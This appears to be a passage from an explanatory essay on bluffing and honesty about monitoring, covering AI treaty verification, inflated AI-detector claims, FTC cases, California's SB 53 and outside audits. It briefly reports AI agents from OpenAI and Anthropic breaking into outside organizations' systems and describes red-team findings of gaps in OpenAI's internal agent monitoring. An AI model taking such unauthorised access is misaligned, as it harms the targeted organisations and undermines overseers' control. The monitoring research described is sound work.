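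Sabotage may also be too weak a punishment. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit, and that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Suppose a government values finishing its project at 10 and would lose 5 from a sabotage campaign, apart from any drop in the project's value. If sabotage destroys the project, the government expects to lose by starting once the chance of detection passes 10/15, or 67%. If sabotage only delays the project and leaves it worth 8, the government still gains 3 when it is caught, so no detection rate, real or claimed, would deter it.

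### Falsely claiming to see a rival's projects

A government could try to fill the gap in detection by falsely announcing that it sees everything in its rival's laboratories. The rival might hold back, especially if it had recently discovered real spies. Refusing to show evidence would not expose the bluff, because governments with real informants also withhold evidence to protect them.

But false accusations would weaken the threat, as they do with AI-text detectors. A government that couldn't really see its rival's projects would be as likely to accuse an innocent rival as a guilty one. A rival that understood this would gain nothing by holding back.

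A government that thinks an attack is coming might even speed up its work to finish first, scatter its chips across many small sites or move them underground. These steps would make real monitoring harder later, just as drug dealers become harder to catch once they learn to hide from police. Officials on the bluffing side might also believe their own intelligence service's exaggerated claims and see no need to negotiate inspections, much as guards with fake bomb detectors stopped searching cars.

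The rival can test the bluff by openly committing a minor violation or planting a false story about a project, then seeing whether anyone reacts. It can also invite inspectors in. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations, an American team visited in May 1999 and found largely empty tunnels. The officials had made an honest mistake, but a bluffer that named a particular site would risk the same embarrassment, and its next accusation would be less credible.

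### Verifying an international agreement

Researchers who study AI treaties assume instead that each side should be able to check the other's claims. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists ten methods. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers, need no permission from the other country. Others depend on access to data centers, chip factories and AI developers, or on chips that report their own location and use.

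Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) shows how inspectors might check what chips have been used for without watching all of them. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the snapshots with the owner's records of its training runs. An owner who had secretly trained a forbidden model could not account for its snapshots with truthful records of permitted training.

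Random inspections are more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one chip used in the run about 95% of the time. If the run used 0.1%, the same sample would include one only 26% of the time. Inspectors could publish these figures, as a tax office might announce its audit rate, and would not need to bluff.

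A government that obeys the agreement has reason to accept such checks if rivals would otherwise attack a project on suspicion alone, because the checks let it prove its innocence. A cheater gains much less from inspections, so accepting them is stronger evidence of compliance than a promise. Inspectors could still steal commercial or military secrets, so much of the research looks for checks that reveal as little as possible. No government has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors sample its AI chips.

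The sampling also covers only chips the inspectors know about. If a country hides 100,000 chips in an undeclared data center, the chance of picking one of them is zero, however large the sample. Inspectors would need a reliable count of every chip produced and sold, along with satellites and informants to look for undeclared sites. If the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 is roughly right, a single year's smuggling could supply such a data center.

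## When AI developers misstate their own monitoring

An AI developer usually describes its monitoring in public, whereas a treaty inspector can report to governments in private. A bluff meant to scare fraudsters therefore also deceives business customers, regulators, investors and the developer's own engineers, unless the developer privately tells them the truth.

### The cost of misleading the wrong people

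Suppose a bank uses an AI provider's model to answer its customers. The provider catches 20% of attempted frauds, and the bank's own checks catch 60% of the rest, so 32 of every 100 attempts succeed. If the provider falsely announces that it catches 95%, and the bank believes this and drops its checks to save money, 80 of every 100 attempts succeed. The announcement would have to deter 60% of fraudsters just to bring successful frauds back to 32. Baghdad's police made the same mistake when they used fake bomb detectors on cars instead of searching them.

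If a developer publishes an inflated figure for its monitoring, any of its engineers who believe it have little reason to ask for a better classifier. Executives who know the figure is false may still put off paying for one, especially if the bluff is working and few violations come to light.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can also make a claim more credible. Suppose a strong monitor and a weak one would each gain 10 if misusers believed its claim to catch half of all violations. But customers who believe the claim drop their own checks, so the weak monitor loses 30 to extra fraud and the strong one loses nothing. Only the strong monitor gains overall from making the claim, so misusers have reason to believe it.

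A developer with weak monitoring can get around this by telling its customers the truth under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators and investors don't give it the same reason to be honest, because it wants them to think highly of its monitoring too.

### Arguments for exaggerating

Admitting a weakness can help people exploit it, which is one argument for inflated or vague claims. But disclosing an overall rate helps them much less than disclosing methods. A fraudster who learns that a provider catches 40% of fraud doesn't learn how to avoid being caught. Detailed breakdowns are riskier, since a provider that admitted catching 60% of fraud in English and 5% in Welsh would soon see more fraud in Welsh. Even an overall rate could encourage some violations if people had imagined a higher one, as the boys in Lochner's study did with car theft. That is a reason to withhold a low rate, but it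 doesn't justify inventing a high one.

Exaggerated and truthful claims about monitoring both take almost no effort to publish on a website, so even a small gain in deterrence could make exaggeration attractive. But in the Uruguayan tax trial, letters that quoted a low audit risk worked about as well as those that quoted a high one. If misusers respond in the same way, exaggeration adds legal risk and little deterrence.

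It is harder to argue against bluffing while developers build a real detector, since a good one may take a year and people will misuse the model in the meantime. Sherman's review of police crackdowns suggests that a short bluff can work if it ends before offenders learn the true risk. A bluff about silent account review is therefore more likely to work than one about a blocking classifier, because silent review is hard to test. But a successful bluff would make building the real detector seem less urgent.

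A developer in this position could instead make a true threat by keeping records of how people use its models and announcing that it will search those records again whenever its detectors improve. Misuse that goes undetected today could then be caught later. This would deter only people who expect a penalty worse than losing an old account. It would also mean storing innocent users' conversations for longer, which would reduce their privacy.

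Competition also gives companies a reason to overstate their monitoring, because customers may prefer a company that claims to catch 95% of misuse to one that admits it catches 40%. That is a reason to punish false claims, so that honest companies don't lose business to dishonest ones.

### Workado's 98% detector

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, has punished Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, for one such claim about AI detection. Workado sold a tool that supposedly distinguished AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed this accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

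CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* reports that Workado did not build the model behind the tool but got it from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. Workado said on its website that the tool was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. In its complaint, as quoted by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, the FTC alleged that the model was trained only on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado never tested it on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. When the model's developers tested it on nonacademic text, it recognized 53.2% of AI-generated passages.

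The 53.2% figure is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. It doesn't by itself establish the FTC's claim that the product "did no better than a coin toss," because overall accuracy also depends on how often the model wrongly flags human writing. On an even mix of AI and human text, the model would be right about 77% of the time if it never flagged human writing and about 52% of the time if it flagged half of it, both far below 98%.

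Workado also sold a professional version, promising that it would turn AI text into "undetectable AI content." A marketer who used it could publish text that Workado's detector had passed, only to have a better detector flag it. The inflated figure could therefore mislead people trying to hide AI use as well as people trying to catch it.

The FTC filed its complaint in April 2025 and made the settlement final that August, by a vote of 3–0. The order requires Workado to:

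- make no claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time;
- keep that evidence;
- email eligible customers about the settlement;
- report on its compliance after one year and in each of the next three years.

The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The evidence must be timely, so a test against an old version of ChatGPT would not support a claim about newer models. The proposed order covered detectors for images and video as well as text, and most of its terms were to last 20 years.

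Workado paid no money under the order and did not admit wrongdoing. Each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088, but the original claim led only to legal fees, bad publicity and perhaps some lost customers. By the deterrence rule, the prospect of the same treatment would do little to deter a company from a first exaggeration.

The case also doesn't show that Workado was bluffing, because the FTC can act against a false or unsupported claim without proving that the company knew it was false. Workado may have trusted a borrowed tool that it had never properly tested.

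### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024, the FTC had taken similar action against Evolv Technologies, whose AI-powered scanners screened people for weapons in more than 800 American schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that the company denied wrongdoing.

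In October 2022, an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all harmless visitors set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv later said that a setting meant to catch more knives would still miss some, cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

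The claim about saving labor matters most for the problem of several audiences. A school that believed the claim could save money by employing fewer people at the door, but those people might have noticed a weapon that the scanner missed.

The settlement let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, so it cost the seller more than Workado's settlement did. All five commissioners approved it, although Melissa Holyoak (2024), who supported the complaint, objected to the cancellation right.

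KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that some Utah schools still valued the scanners as deterrents. They may be right, because a student who thinks the scanner finds every knife has a good reason to leave one at home. But students walk through the scanners every day and can see that laptops and water bottles set off the alarms, so they may come to doubt them sooner than the administrators who bought the system.

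### What the law forbids

The FTC's advertising rules also cover AI developers, and several newer laws apply specifically to companies that build the most capable models. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Law | Statements it covers | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act | Deceptive claims to consumers | Often none at first, then $53,088 per breach of an order | In force |
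| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers' safety disclosures | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to regulators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
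| US securities law | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | Varies | In force |

California's SB 53 is the law that most directly addresses such misstatements. It bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, and they may not misstate whether they follow it. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A knowing bluff would fail this test, and a sincere claim might fail too if the developer had never checked it.

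The ban covers only part of what developers say about monitoring. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim about detecting attempts to build biological weapons would probably count, but one about catching romance scams or student essays probably wouldn't.

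A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The deterrence rule also applies to developers. If a false claim wins a contract worth $5 million, a $1 million penalty cannot deter it, even if the developer is certain to be caught. A $10 million penalty would deter it if the developer thought the chance of being caught was above 50%. Repeated false statements could bring several penalties, and a developer would also fear for its reputation, so the law may deter more than this example suggests.

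The ban could also encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This seems right for interviews and blog posts, but large developers must still publish their frameworks and the results of their risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

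As of early December 2026, California's attorney general, who enforces the law, does not appear to have brought a public case over a false statement. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover a summer 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company.

New York and Illinois have passed laws broadly similar to California's SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from knowingly making misleading omissions as well as false statements in their safety documents. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53.

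The EU can impose much larger penalties. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into outside organizations' systems.

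The requests covered outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. That means the disclosures left out information the office wanted, not that they were false. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

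Securities law protects investors, not the people monitoring is supposed to protect, but it covers any statement important enough to affect a decision to invest. In 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. The same year, the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that a company can violate the main antifraud rule by telling a half-truth, but not merely by staying silent. A developer that never mentions its detection rate would therefore be safer than one that advertises its success with English text and omits its failures in other languages.

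### Overstatement, omission and bluff

People who accuse a developer of misleading the public about its monitoring may mean quite different things:

- An overstatement claims more than the evidence supports. The speaker may believe it, as Workado may have done.
- An omission leaves out something the audience would want to know, such as the number of requests to use television detection equipment that the BBC withheld.
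- A deliberate bluff is an overstatement or omission that the developer knows to be misleading and relies on.

There is no publicly documented case of a frontier AI developer deliberately bluffing about its monitoring by telling potential misusers that its detection rate was high when it knew the rate was low. The published evidence shows gaps in monitoring, selective case studies and totals without denominators.

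This absence is only weak evidence that developers don't bluff. To prove a bluff, an investigator would need the company's internal test results and evidence that whoever made the public claim had seen them. Outsiders rarely get either. A threat report that describes 20 impressive catches can also lead readers to overestimate the detection rate without containing a false sentence, and only the company knows whether it intended that.

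Employees are the people most likely to expose a bluff. SB 53 requires large developers to set up a way for staff to report violations anonymously, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited who qualifies for protection, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost protection. If a developer hires contractors to review flagged conversations, those contractors may know better than most employees how much its monitoring misses.

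### Outside audits

An outside audit can test a developer's claims without waiting for a whistleblower. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that researchers from METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research found gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it uses internally. OpenAI has since said it fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

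A week after METR's report, OpenAI gave its own account in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Probes first read signals inside the model. An AI reviewer and investigating agents then examine suspicious activity, and people respond to what they find. OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but outsiders would have to repeat those tests to know how well the new system works.

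Under a voluntary accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed to hire external auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each company must have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

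The controls are directly relevant to monitoring because they are supposed to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and have no results for months or years.

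It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI monitoring is harder to measure than factory emissions, but an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient.

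Governments could do some of the checking. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It concludes that the state needs stronger evaluation capacity to do this. Independent experts may be hard to find, since one of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

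### Telling the truth without helping evaders

A developer can publish how well its monitoring works without revealing its methods. Suppose outside testers plant 200 realistic violations without telling the monitoring team which accounts they are using, and the team catches 84. The developer can then truthfully report a detection rate of 42%, with a margin of error of about seven points. It should also publish its false-alarm rate, the share of activity it monitors and what usually happens to people it catches.

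The measured catch rate depends on which violations the testers choose. A system might catch 80% of careless fraudsters and 5% of skilled ones, so an average would lead customers to overestimate how often it catches the skilled ones. Separate rates for easy and difficult tests would be more informative, but the test descriptions shouldn't reveal which tricks worked.

METR's test of OpenAI shows how an auditor can give a company more detail than it gives the public. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page confidential report, while the public got a much shorter account. This let the company fix specific weaknesses before attackers learned about them, without letting it decide alone what the public heard about its performance.

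SB 53 similarly makes it possible for a regulator to learn that a detector is weak without would-be attackers learning it too. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must justify what they remove. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the office keeps these summaries confidential.

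Random checks can show how the system performs on real misuse, which planted tests may not resemble. Suppose reviewers closely examine 10,000 accounts chosen at random from 10 million and find 20 violators, eight of whom the usual system had flagged. That suggests a detection rate of 40%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. Each account would have only a one in 1,000 chance of review, so the checks would do more to measure detection than to deter misuse. They also require people to read innocent users' conversations, which limits how many checks a developer can justify.

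Some developers already publish weaknesses in their methods. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) explains where each of the company's testing methods falls short, and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by OpenAI's models. These disclosures concern the models' conduct rather than the share of misuse that OpenAI catches, which would be more awkward to publish.

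A developer might find that it catches very little serious misuse, say 5%. It could reasonably tell its regulator and business customers at once, fix what it can, and publish the result a few months later. In the meantime, it could truthfully tell everyone else that it monitors for misuse and bans the accounts it catches, as long as it doesn't suggest that it catches most misuse.
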